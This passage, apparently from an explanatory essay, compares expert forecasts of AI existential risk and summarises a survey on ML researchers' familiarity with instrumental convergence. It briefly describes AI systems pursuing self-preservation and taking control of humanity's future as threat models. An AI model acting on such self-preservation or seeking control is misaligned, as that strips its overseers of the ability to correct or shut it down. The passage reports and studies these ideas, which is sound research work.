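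The groups' forecasts were also much closer when they covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The concerned participants gave a median 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. The sceptics therefore did think AI could go badly wrong, but mostly expected it to happen later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so they disagreed less about when it would arrive than about how quickly it would take over.

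Omitted pathways may still have contributed to the groups' disagreement. One reader compared the groups' summaries of the concerned position and noticed that the concerned participants listed first the argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary left this argument out. Someone who pictures one route to disaster, and not the many ways protection could fail, will give a lower forecast. People also don't always use a pathway they know about, as the experiments with invented stars showed. The institute left the question of how much different stories about AI mattered within each group to later research.

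The definition everyone used covered extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, but not a future in which AI takes control and keeps a large human population alive. One critic thought the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI takeover. Like Carlsmith's total, the 20% and 0.12% figures do not estimate the whole risk from AI.

Unfamiliarity with particular arguments may matter more among AI researchers in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. It is an important step in many accounts of how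 AI could take power, and the least concerned participants knew the least about such ideas.

They may have been unconcerned because they had never considered the pathway, or they may have seen no reason to study a danger they didn't believe in. Their other answers suggest that they also held a different view of AI. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated tended to think future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, and that people could always switch it off if it misbehaved. If they are right about the off switch, the pathway can't lead to catastrophe, and leaving it out of a forecast isn't neglect. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a single fellowship, and people who work on AI safety are bound to know its vocabulary. The sceptics in the 2023 project are a useful comparison because they had learned the arguments and remained unconvinced.
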